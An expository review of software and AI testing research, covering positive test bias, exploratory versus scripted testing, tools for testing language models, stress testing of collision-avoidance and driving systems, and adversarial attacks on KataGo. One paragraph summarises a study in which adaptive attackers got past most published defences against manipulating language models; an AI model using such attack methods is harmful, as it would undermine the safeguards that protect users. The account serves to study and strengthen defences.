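Suppose a student guesses that each number must be two more than the last. She proposes 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, then 1-3-5, and hears each time that the numbers fit. A thousand more such tests would give the same result, because the actual rule is that the numbers must increase, and numbers that go up by two always do. To discover her mistake, she has to propose numbers that she expects to break the rule, such as 2-6-10, and learn that they fit.

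With a different rule, the same two tests would have different effects on her guess:

| Wason's rule, had it been | Result of 1-3-5, which she expects to fit | Result of 2-6-10, which she expects not to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | Fits, as expected | Fits, so her guess is wrong |
| Even numbers that go up by two | Does not fit, so her guess is wrong | Does not fit, as expected |
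| Any increasing even numbers | Does not fit, so her guess is wrong | Fits, so her guess is wrong |

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha drew on cases like these in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). They define a positive test as a test of a case that should fit the guess. They point out that a positive test can refute the guess unless the true rule covers every case the guess covers, as it does in Wason's task.

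They also argue that positive testing is often better. Suppose the guess and the true rule each cover a share p of all cases, and let x be the share that the guess covers but the rule does not. Since the guess and the rule cover equal shares, x is also the share that the rule covers but the guess does not. A randomly chosen positive test exposes the mistake with probability x/p, and a randomly chosen negative test does so with probability x/(1 − p). Positive tests are therefore better whenever p is less than one half. If p is 1 per cent and x is 0.5 per cent, the chance of exposing the mistake is 50 per cent with a positive test and about 0.5 per cent with a negative test.

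Which tests a software tester should run depends on what she is guessing. If she suspects that a filter blocks some rare kind of message, she should mostly send messages of that kind. But if she guesses that the filter works, her guess covers nearly every message, so p is close to 1, and messages she expects the filter to handle correctly will rarely surprise her.

### Positive tests in software

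Software testers seem to start out believing that the program works. Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, describe two experiments in which people of varying expertise tested programs against written specifications. The participants tended to test only whether the program did what it was specified to do. Greater expertise and fuller specifications only partly reduced this tendency.

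Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, also varied whether the program contained errors and found the bias in every condition. They then asked testers to think aloud while working, and concluded that the specification drives the hypotheses testers form. A review from a 1993 conference, *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, reports a ratio of about four to one between tests designed to show that the program works and tests that challenge it. When skilled computer scientists had no specification, they invented one and still favoured positive tests. A tester of a learned system, which usually has only a partial specification, may do the same.

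Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, combined an experiment at the University of Oulu in Finland with three replications. In the Oulu experiment, 43 master's students designed tests for a music application from its requirements. The experimenters counted a test as consistent if the requirements mentioned the behaviour, even when that behaviour was to reject bad input. For example, if the requirements say that a telephone field rejects letters, typing letters is a consistent test, while typing a plus sign, which they don't mention, is an inconsistent one. The students designed considerably more consistent tests than inconsistent ones, although their lecturers had encouraged them to design inconsistent tests and the experimenters' final list had 18 possible consistent tests and 50 inconsistent ones.

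Half the Oulu students had 30 minutes and the rest had 60, and the shorter time did not increase the bias. Across all four experiments, however, Salman and colleagues found that time pressure increased it significantly.

These experiments count the tests people chose, and choosing mostly positive tests isn't necessarily a mistake. If users mostly do what the specification describes, a random sample of real use will also be mostly positive tests. The bias does harm when failures lie outside the specification and nobody looks there. Some evidence suggests that failures do lie there. In an industrial experiment on test-driven development, Causevic and colleagues (2013) found that negative tests were more likely than positive ones to detect defects.

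### Exploratory and scripted testing compared

If specifications narrow what people test, testers who work without prepared test cases might find more faults. Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius ran the first controlled comparison in 2007, using jEdit, an open-source text editor to which they had added faults. Each of 79 students tested one set of features with test cases they had written beforehand and another set without any. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) repeated the experiment with 51 students and without the time limit. *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) used the same editor, but the participants included working testers as well as students, and each person used only one of the two methods.

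| | 2007 experiment | 2013 replication | Afzal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 79 students | 51 students | 46 students, 24 practitioners |
| Time allowed | 90 minutes, after writing test cases | No limit | 90 minutes, including writing test cases |
| Defects per person, exploratory | 7.04 | 5.47 | 8.34 |
| Defects per person, scripted | 6.37 | 6.06 | 1.83 |
| Average hours, exploratory | 1.5 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
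| Average hours, scripted | 8.5 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| False reports | About twice as many with scripts | 1.84 exploratory, 2.90 scripted | No significant difference |

The time spent writing test cases helps explain why the results seem to conflict. In 2007 the students spent about seven hours writing them before the 90-minute session, and the two methods found similar numbers of defects. The numbers were also similar in the replication, where students spent about 14 hours writing and five hours testing. Afzal and colleagues gave the scripted group only 90 minutes for both writing and testing. People who might otherwise have written for a day had little time left to test, so it isn't surprising that they found less than a quarter as many defects as the exploratory group.

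The experiments therefore support the claim that exploratory testing finds more defects per hour, at least the first time someone tests a program. In the replication, students found an average of 1.49 defects an hour without test cases and 0.33 with them, counting the time spent writing the test cases. There is much weaker evidence that exploration finds more defects when time is plentiful. The small differences in the first two experiments point in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. They don't prove that the methods are equal either, because Itkonen and Mäntylä calculate that their comparison had a power of only 0.39, meaning roughly a 39 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the size they saw.

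A comparison of first rounds also ignores the fact that test cases can be reused. But running the prepared cases by hand took the students 5.4 hours, longer than the 4.6 hours they spent exploring, so reusing the cases by hand would never have made up for the time spent writing them. If a machine could run the cases without taking up any of the testers' time, the 14 hours of writing would be less than the time needed for four or more rounds of exploring. This estimate leaves out the work of automating the cases and keeping them up to date, and the repeated cases would serve mainly as regression tests.

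The scripted testers in the first two experiments also made more false reports, which included duplicates, reports of defects that did not exist and reports nobody could understand. Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that a tester with a test case reports each departure from it without asking what caused the departure. If the test case is wrong, she may report correct behaviour as a defect. The students had written these cases themselves, so they can't have misunderstood someone else's instructions.

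The false-report figures from Afzal and colleagues are harder to use because they are inconsistent. Afzal and colleagues report totals of 27 for the exploratory group and 44 for the scripted group, a difference that was not significant. But their separate figures for students and practitioners in the exploratory group, 35 and 9, add up to 44 rather than 27.

It is also unclear whether exploration finds different kinds of defect. Neither of the first two experiments found a significant difference in type, severity or difficulty. In Afzal and colleagues' experiment, about 35 per cent of the defects found by exploration appeared only with a combination of two or more inputs, compared with 21 per cent of those found with test cases. But the scripted testers had so little time that they may have written only the simplest cases, which could explain the gap.

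The tester Michael Bolton, in DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, criticises the 2007 experiment and objects to the common habit of treating exploratory testing as a technique. The experimenters, however, let students use the same techniques under both methods, such as trying values at the edge of a permitted range, so the comparison was between having test cases and not having them. In the replication, they did not observe how students chose their next test, and they acknowledge that some may have worked at random. The experiments thus measure the effect of working without a script, but do not show how much steering contributed to it.

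### People testing language models

User studies with learned language models examined whether some structure helps a tester who has no complete specification. In 2020 Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*. It gives the tester a list of general abilities to check, such as handling negation or names, and templates that turn one idea into many test sentences. It also includes tests that need no labelled answers. For example, changing a person's name in a sentence should usually not change a model's verdict on whether the sentence is positive.

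Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people with experience of language software to spend two hours testing a model that decided whether two questions meant the same thing. Six worked unaided, six had the list of abilities, and six had both the list and the templates. The unaided testers covered about three abilities each and found 2.2 serious bugs on average. Those with only the list covered more than seven abilities and found 5.5 bugs, and those who also had the templates found 6.2. Most of the gain came from showing people which other abilities to test. That fits the experiments on positive testing, in which testers rarely went beyond the ideas they took from a document.

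Two years later, Ribeiro and Lundberg's *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* introduced AdaTest, which steers the search for bugs. A language model proposes tests, and the person, still the oracle, decides which results are failures. The program then uses those failures to propose more tests like them. Ribeiro and Lundberg reported that experts and non-experts using AdaTest were five to ten times as effective at finding bugs as people using existing methods. Because the search is steered toward failures, that figure measures how well people find bugs and can't be used to estimate how often a model fails. Both studies tested models far weaker than those of 2026, so their bug counts are weak evidence about current systems.

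*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. The defences' developers had mostly tested them against fixed collections of attacks or weak automated ones, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and a public competition with more than 500 participants, and got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. The results show that a defence can pass a fixed adversarial test and still fail against people who adjust their attempts. It is unclear how much of the gain came from this adjustment, because a large group competing for prizes also puts in far more effort than one tester with a list.

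### Does the result depend on the tester?

A common objection to exploratory testing is that its results depend on who does it. In Afzal and colleagues' experiment, the practitioners had about four years' testing experience on average and the students had less than four months. In exploratory testing, the practitioners found an average of ten defects each and the students 7.5. With test cases, the practitioners averaged 2.6 and the students 1.4. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the proportional gap between the groups was at least as large with test cases as without them.

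In the replication, the number of defects each tester found varied about as much with scripted testing as with exploratory testing. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically differ from the average, was 39 per cent of the average number of defects for exploratory testing and 38 per cent for scripted testing. Scripts did not reduce the variation, probably because everyone wrote their own. If one skilled person wrote the test cases for everyone, the results might vary less, but they would then depend on that person's skill.

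These comparisons probably understate the value of experience. Nearly everybody knows how a text editor should behave, so the practitioners had little special knowledge to use. Afzal and colleagues had also chosen the best 65 per cent of the students on their course. In the replication, three to four times as many students complained that they knew too little about the editor when they explored as when they used test cases, because writing the cases had made them study it.

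A tester's knowledge can also narrow their search. For *Exploratory Testing: One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues held focus groups with 20 people at four companies in Sweden. One participant said that every time new people joined the team, they found new defects. Itkonen and Mäntylä cite a review of testing experiments which concludes that combining different people finds more faults than combining different techniques. An organisation worried about depending on one tester could therefore use several, including someone new to the product.

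The focus groups also discussed how much freedom a tester should have. Ghazi and colleagues distinguish five degrees of exploration by what the tester receives before starting:

- In freestyle testing, she receives only the system.
- With a high degree of exploration, she also has a general goal, such as checking that a phone can use a memory card as internal storage.
- A medium degree adds restrictions, such as particular risks or functions to cover.
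- With a low degree, she follows set steps but chooses her own data, for example which files to copy to the card.
- A full script specifies the data too.

Participants thought that more freedom helped testers find unknown defects and think critically, but made it harder to reproduce a defect or trace what they had tested. They judged coverage easy to trace when the degree of exploration was medium or lower, and preferred low exploration or full scripts for checking legal requirements. These are opinions, and three of the four companies mostly used scripts, so many participants were judging methods they had seldom used.

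*A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to use testers' opinions to divide testing time among different degrees of exploration. Seven testers at Ericsson, each with at least 15 years' experience, divided 100 points among 17 considerations, such as learning and ease of reproducing defects. They also rated each degree of exploration from 1 to 3 on every consideration. A degree's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the points for that consideration. Its share of all the degrees' combined scores is its recommended share of testing time.

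Ericsson, which mostly used scripts, was advised to spend more time exploring, but the method's scoring nearly guarantees that advice. Every score must lie between 100 and 300, so even if scripts received the highest possible score and the other four degrees the lowest, scripts would get only 300/700, or about 43 per cent, of the time. Any company that scripts most of its testing will therefore be advised to script less, whatever its testers think. The discussion may still have been useful to the testers, but the percentages are not evidence about the best mixture.

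The objection that nobody can repeat an exploratory test is partly right. A tester who records her inputs and the system's version during a session can often repeat a particular failure. Repeating the search is harder, because another person may react differently to the first surprise and go on to test something else. This matters little if the aim is to find failures that others can then check, but it matters a great deal if a company wants to compare two versions of a system, since a change in the number of failures might come from the tester.

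### What students and planted faults leave unknown

Most participants in these experiments were students, whom Itkonen and Mäntylä consider representative of testers with less than two years' experience in industry. An experienced tester might write good test cases in much less than 14 hours, which would reduce exploration's advantage per hour, but she might also explore better. Afzal and colleagues' experiment included 24 practitioners, but they too had only 90 minutes for everything, so it doesn't show how experience would change the comparison. Students in the replication also earned marks for the number of defects they found, which may have encouraged doubtful reports.

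In the replication, the experimenters had planted 24 of the 48 known defects. Planted defects make it possible to say what a tester missed, but they may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The software also had many defects. Itkonen and Mäntylä estimate about 6.2 per thousand lines of code in one feature, and they warn against applying their results to software with very few. They suggest that exploration might remove most defects first and more rigorous methods might then find the rest, but they did not test this.

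The experiments also count defects without weighting them by how often each would affect users, so a high score is compatible with the "debugger's nightmare" that Frankl and colleagues describe. A learned spam filter, unlike jEdit, has no manual that describes the correct behaviour, so its tester's false reports may depend more on her own judgement than the students' did.

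## Experiments that search fixed, trained systems for failures

A computer program can choose tests too, if someone specifies what it should vary and how it should use each result to pick the next test. It can run far more tests than a person and log every one, so others can repeat the whole search, not only the failures it found. This works best on a fixed system. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, the program can return to an earlier test and change one thing, and any difference in the result will be due to that change.

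### Searching for the border between two answers

Zhu and Bayley automated the search for a classifier's borders, the places where a small change in the input changes the answer. Their simplest program picks two inputs at random. If the classifier gives them different answers, the program tests the midpoint between them. The answer there must differ from the answer at at least one end, so a border lies between the midpoint and that end. The program keeps that half and repeats the process.

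Suppose the spam filter delivers an urgent invoice for €100 but blocks the same invoice for €900. Five more tests narrow the gap:

| Sum tested | Result | A border lies between |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | Blocked | €100 and €500 |
| €300 | Delivered | €300 and €500 |
| €400 | Blocked | €300 and €400 |
| €350 | Delivered | €350 and €400 |
| €375 | Blocked | €350 and €375 |

After n midpoint tests the gap is 800/2^n euros, so ten tests bring it below one euro. A tester who raised the sum one euro at a time from €100 would send at least 250 messages before the filter blocked one. The tester can use the formula to decide beforehand how many tests will bring the pair close enough. For this reason, Zhu and Bayley's programs stop after a fixed number of halvings. Zhu and Bayley also prove the corresponding guarantee for inputs with many features.

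The search finds one border on the line between two inputs, but there may be others. If the filter also blocked sums between €150 and €200, none of the tests in the table would reveal it. Zhu and Bayley therefore repeat the search from many starting points. They also wrote two programs that start from a single input, alter it step by step until the answer changes, and then begin halving. One makes the same change at every step (a directed walk), and the other picks each change at random (a random walk).

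They first tried the programs on ten classifiers they had coded by hand, each with two numerical inputs and borders in shapes such as boxes, circles and triangles. They knew where these borders were, and every border pair they checked was in the right place. They then trained 48 models on three public datasets, which covered red wine quality, mushroom edibility and bank customers who give up their credit cards. On average, 34.48 per cent of searches found a border, and each pair took 26.32 runs of the model. Random walks did best, succeeding in 50.10 per cent of searches.

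The poor results are more instructive than the averages. Directed walks found a border in only 4.10 per cent of searches on the mushroom models, because changing a single feature of a mushroom seldom changes whether the model classes it as edible. No program found a border in two of the bank models, because they predicted that every customer would stay. These were the least accurate bank models, so the search found nothing in two of the models that most needed attention. Zhu and Bayley had to leave such cases out of the average search effort, because the effort is counted as infinite when no border is found.

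The search needs no oracle, because the program only checks whether two answers differ. This makes it easy to run, but someone still has to judge whether each border is in the right place, for example whether the filter should start blocking urgent invoices at around €360. Zhu and Bayley did not count the misplaced borders or compare their programs with random testing. Their experiments therefore show that the search can map a classifier's borders, but not that it finds more faults than random testing.

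### Searching for a likely path to a failure

Some failures come from a sequence of events, such as two aircraft turning towards each other at the wrong moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search for such a sequence as a series of decisions. The system under test runs inside a simulator. At each time step the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another vehicle's movement, and the simulator works out what happens next. The program uses reinforcement learning, which means that it receives a numerical reward and adjusts its choices to increase the total. The reward has three parts:

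- a fixed bonus, R_E, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far the system was from failing
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in the current state s

The penalty −d guides the search before the program has found any failure, because a near miss incurs a smaller penalty than a wide one. The logarithms make likely failures score higher than unlikely ones. Suppose two paths of three steps both end in a collision. The disturbances have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first path, and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 on the second. Multiplying these gives the first path a probability of 2.5 per cent and the second 0.08 per cent. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the first path scores higher, with a total of −3.7 against −7.1. The bonus has to be large enough to outweigh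 these terms, or the program may choose a likely run with no failure.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not read or set. To return to an earlier moment in a simulation, the search program replayed the same random numbers from the start, which works only if the system hasn't changed between runs. The search program chose how the simulated pilots flew, except that they always obeyed ACAS X's climb and descend instructions after a delay of three or five seconds. It built a tree of the choices it had tried, ran the simulator more often along branches that had scored well, and sometimes returned to branches it had tried less often.

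A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, after 2,000 runs of each encounter, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Lee and colleagues also ran ordinary random simulation on the two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time, and it found none. The 18 per cent figure is not a collision rate, because the starting positions were already chosen as dangerous and the program steered the pilots towards a near collision.

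They also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the program for making one fail while the other stayed safe. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions, for a total of 27,000. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of them. When they reversed the roles, TCAS alone failed in 39. These counts depend on how well the program searched, so they are weak evidence about which system is safer. Better evidence comes from a set of about six million simulated encounters, in which the probability of a near collision was about a fifth lower with ACAS X. The paired search is more useful for finding cases where a new version fails and the old one didn't, and Lee and colleagues suggest it for regression testing.

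Researchers have since applied the method to other systems, including flight management systems, automated driving and large language models, according to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). The review recommends stress tests for finding weaknesses and guiding improvements, but warns that they can't guarantee performance because they don't cover every possible scenario.

### Learning to predict failures

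Adaptive stress testing needs some measure of how close the system came to failing. Without one, it has little to guide its search until it finds a failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), covers cases where the only result is whether the system failed. They tested two kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning. One drove a simulated car round a track and failed if the car hit a wall, and the other kept a simulated human body standing and failed if the body fell.

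Uesato and colleagues' search program uses a neural network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely the agent is to fail. Training this network requires examples of failures, but a typical standing agent fell only about once in 110,000 runs. They therefore used records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which had fallen far more often during training. They assume that the weaker versions fail in related ways. The network may badly overestimate how often the final agent fails and still be useful, as long as it ranks the starting conditions correctly by risk. To find a failure, the program draws a batch of ordinary starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

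For the median standing agent, the program needed 33 runs to find a failure and random testing needed 110,000, a reduction of about 3,100 times. For driving, the figures were 5 and 1,000. The time saved was smaller because the network also has to be trained. Including training, the search was 61 times faster for standing and 27 times faster for driving. By the rule of three, the standing agent's developer would need about 330,000 random runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, whereas training the agent had taken fewer than 300,000 runs.

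Uesato and colleagues also reran the agent in situations where it had failed during training, starting with the most recent, much as a regression test does. This often beat random testing, taking a median of about 10,000 runs to find a failure in the standing agents. But one of the five standing agents passed every one of its old failures and still fell in other situations, because it had learned to cope with those particular cases without losing the underlying weakness.

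The same network can help estimate how often the agent fails. The program accepts a randomly drawn starting condition with probability √f, where f is the condition's predicted risk of failure, so a condition with a predicted risk of 1 per cent is ten times as likely to be tested as one at 0.01 per cent. It then weights each failure by 1/√f to correct for testing risky conditions more often. To have a 95 per cent chance of coming within a factor of three of the true rate, random testing needed 14 times as many runs as the program for driving and 34 times as many for standing. The saving is smaller than in the search for a single failure because the program has to account for every kind of failure and can't stop at the easiest one to find.

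This estimate is most likely to be wrong when the network assigns almost no risk to a situation in which the agent does fail. The program will then seldom test that situation, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues expect their network to mostly overestimate risk, since it learned from weaker agents, but they accept that the method is insufficient if the final agent fails in ways quite unlike the earlier ones. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) cites later work on testing such agents with searches that use surrogate models, which approximate the full test with less computation, and with searches that use curiosity.

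### Making simulated traffic more dangerous

Traffic gives a tester many more places to intervene than a starting position does, because any nearby driver may do something awkward at any moment. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the simulated vehicles around an automated car to create danger. Most of these vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that a selected vehicle will make a hostile move, such as cutting in.

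Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because nearly all driving is uneventful, so informative moments made up too little of the training data. In a preliminary experiment, Feng and colleagues removed the 99.3 per cent of time steps when no crash was near and trained only on the rest. The network learned to cause crashes from this reduced data but made no progress with the full data.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.321 per cent of tests in the hostile traffic, compared with about 0.000016 per cent in natural traffic. The raw figure therefore overstates the car's natural crash rate by a factor of about 20,000. The program can correct for this by weighting each crash according to how much more likely it made the hostile moves. After weighting, the overall crash rate and the rates for different types and severities of crash agreed with those from natural traffic.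 Feng and colleagues could check this only because they had also simulated about 234 million tests in natural traffic.

| Experiment | Task | Random tests | Guided tests | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, driving | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Uesato and colleagues, standing | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Uesato and colleagues, driving | Estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
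| Uesato and colleagues, standing | Estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |
| Feng and colleagues, highway | Estimate the crash rate | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Feng and colleagues, roundabout | Estimate the crash rate | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

These savings can't be used to rank the methods. Random testing takes longer when failures are rarer, so a method can look better because the system it tested fails less often. The two teams also required different degrees of precision. The counts of guided tests leave out the work of training the network, although Feng and colleagues reused theirs on a second car model without retraining it and still cut testing by a factor of about 1,000.

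Traffic that produces many crashes can still give a poor estimate of the crash rate. In one version of the experiment, the network learned from traffic that it controlled. Crashes became much more frequent as training went on, but the weighted estimate came out too low. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data under a separate, fixed set of probabilities.

They also tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving program Autoware, on physical tracks with simulated vehicles around it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports a later test of Autoware at Mcity, a test track in Michigan, that put its crash rate at about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. The human rate was three crashes per million miles, so Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles. Some crashes happened because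 Autoware had the right of way and did not give it up when another vehicle failed to yield. Another fault appeared only when a merging vehicle was in one particular position relative to the car. The paper argues that tests built from prepared scenarios would have been very unlikely to find such a fault, which is plausible because someone would have had to think of that position first.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), explains how the test chooses its hostile moves. The test scores each move by multiplying how often drivers make it by how likely it is to cause a crash, and estimates that likelihood using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. The same test can therefore be used on many cars without knowledge of how they work. But a situation that is easy for people and hard for a particular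 car will get a low score, so the test may seldom produce it. By 2026 other researchers were treating the general approach as established. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026), for example, cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learned methods can expose failures, and proposes using measures of risk to guide the driving program as well.

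### Artificial failures

A program that is allowed to change anything in a simulator can nearly always produce a failure. Lee and colleagues point out, for example, that no driving system could avoid a crash if an oncoming car swerved into its lane at the last moment. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020) describes a search program that learned to fill the simulator with dense fog. The fog disabled the car's perception, and the car stopped in the middle of its drive. Dense fog does occur, and a car that stops in the road may cause an accident, but developers already know that fog interferes with perception.

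Many of the near collisions in the ACAS X study are also extremely unlikely in operation, according to Lee and colleagues. In some, a pilot first did the opposite of what the system instructed and then obeyed it. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. Guarding against every sudden manoeuvre could even do harm, because the system would have to warn pilots more often about aircraft that posed no danger.

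The usual reply is that the search program should take likelihood into account, as the logarithms in the reward do, or stay within realistic limits. Uesato and colleagues allow only starting conditions from the distribution on which the agent trained, and Feng and colleagues base their traffic on recorded driving. Both measures help, but they depend on the accuracy of the underlying model of the world. For example, ACAS X alerts pilots to nearby traffic well before it tells them to climb or descend, but the simulator left out the effect of those alerts. Lee and colleagues conclude that sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts. The likelihood term also only ranks failures. If all of them are extremely unlikely, the program will still return the most likely one, and a person has to decide whether it matters.

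Strict limits on which inputs to search can also exclude failures worth finding. A search limited to training data, for example, cannot test how the system handles anything new. Zhu and Bayley let their programs reach impossible inputs, such as a person two metres tall who weighs 20 kilograms, because users mistype numbers and the tester may want to know what happens then. Limiting a search to likely situations can also miss failures that matter for security, because an attacker can deliberately create a situation that would almost never arise by chance, as people have done against Go-playing programs.

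An artificial situation can expose a real fault. The three-aircraft encounters in the ACAS X study began with the aircraft evenly spaced around a circle and all flying towards its centre, an unusual arrangement in real traffic. In some of these encounters, ACAS X told all three to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. This happened because the aircraft agree in pairs on which will climb and which will descend, and with three aircraft those agreements can conflict. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it in both ACAS X and TCAS. How likely the test situation is therefore matters less than whether the same cause could produce failures in ordinary use, and finding that out requires diagnosing the failure.

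### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search program found no near collision. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether a near collision was impossible in such cases or the program failed to find one. Formal verification can rule out failures within a mathematical model, but they note that it is hard to apply to systems this large.

If a system completes 2,000 random runs without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The same result from a steered search does not bound the failure rate. Suppose a collision-avoidance system fails in 1 per cent of ordinary encounters, and all of these failures occur when the aircraft start far apart. A search program that has learned to bring aircraft close together may never test such an encounter, however long it runs, whereas 300 random encounters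 would have a 95 per cent chance of including a failure.

A bound is possible if the tester knows how the program's choices compare with real use. Let q be the failure rate in real use, and let k be the largest factor by which the program makes any situation rarer than it is there. If k is 10, even the most neglected situation comes up at least a tenth as often as in real use. Each test then fails with probability at least q/k, and the rule of three becomes

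q ≤ 3k/n

after n clean tests. If the program could avoid some situations altogether, k has no upper limit and neither does the bound. The easiest way to limit k is to mix in random tests. A program that draws one test in ten from the operating distribution, and spends the other nine wherever it likes, has a k of at most 10. After 30,000 clean tests the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, the same bound as the 3,000 random tests would have given by themselves.

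Uesato and colleagues suggest something similar for estimating a failure rate. A developer can run random and guided tests in parallel, then use the random estimate if the random tests have found at least several failures, and the guided estimate otherwise. At worst this takes twice as many tests as random testing alone. Both estimates apply to the simulator's mix of situations, which may contain less fog than real traffic.

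## Experiments that test systems before and after further learning

The searches described above ran on systems that did not change between tests. Once a developer trains a system further, earlier results cover only the old version, and the guaranteed bound on failures loosens with every output that changes. Several teams have measured the effects of further training by testing a system before and after it. Some were trying to repair a known fault. Others trained a system on one narrow task and found that its behaviour had changed on tasks that seemed unrelated.

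### A search that beat a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its record suggested that no human could beat it. For example, it had beaten ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals.

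In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning a move, it could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but it could not see the network's parameters. A new attacker would have lost every game against the full program, so it started against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

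The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass while behind on points, then passed too and won. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which remained about as strong in ordinary play.

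Wang and colleagues repeated the whole search against the patched program, and the new attacker found a different weakness. A regression test made from the lost games would have shown only that the patch worked. In the new attack, called the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and the attacker surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

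A Go program's search effort is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of future positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, but the attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. When KataGo used ten million visits, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it had found a particular weakness in KataGo without becoming a good player. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the attacker's game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

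### Retraining KataGo and attacking it again

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games in positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Even without search, the retrained program won 1,882 of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research.

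After further training of its own, equivalent to 1,155 days on a single graphics processor, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the cyclic attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then attacked later versions, which had received more than twice as much training against the attack.

| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
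|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, before retraining | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 32 | 0% | 9% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
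| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(Wang and colleagues originally put the first attacker's share at 14 per cent, because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's training.)

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents it from recapturing. In February 2024 the developers added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training, but another attacker still beat the May 2024 version with a cyclic attack.

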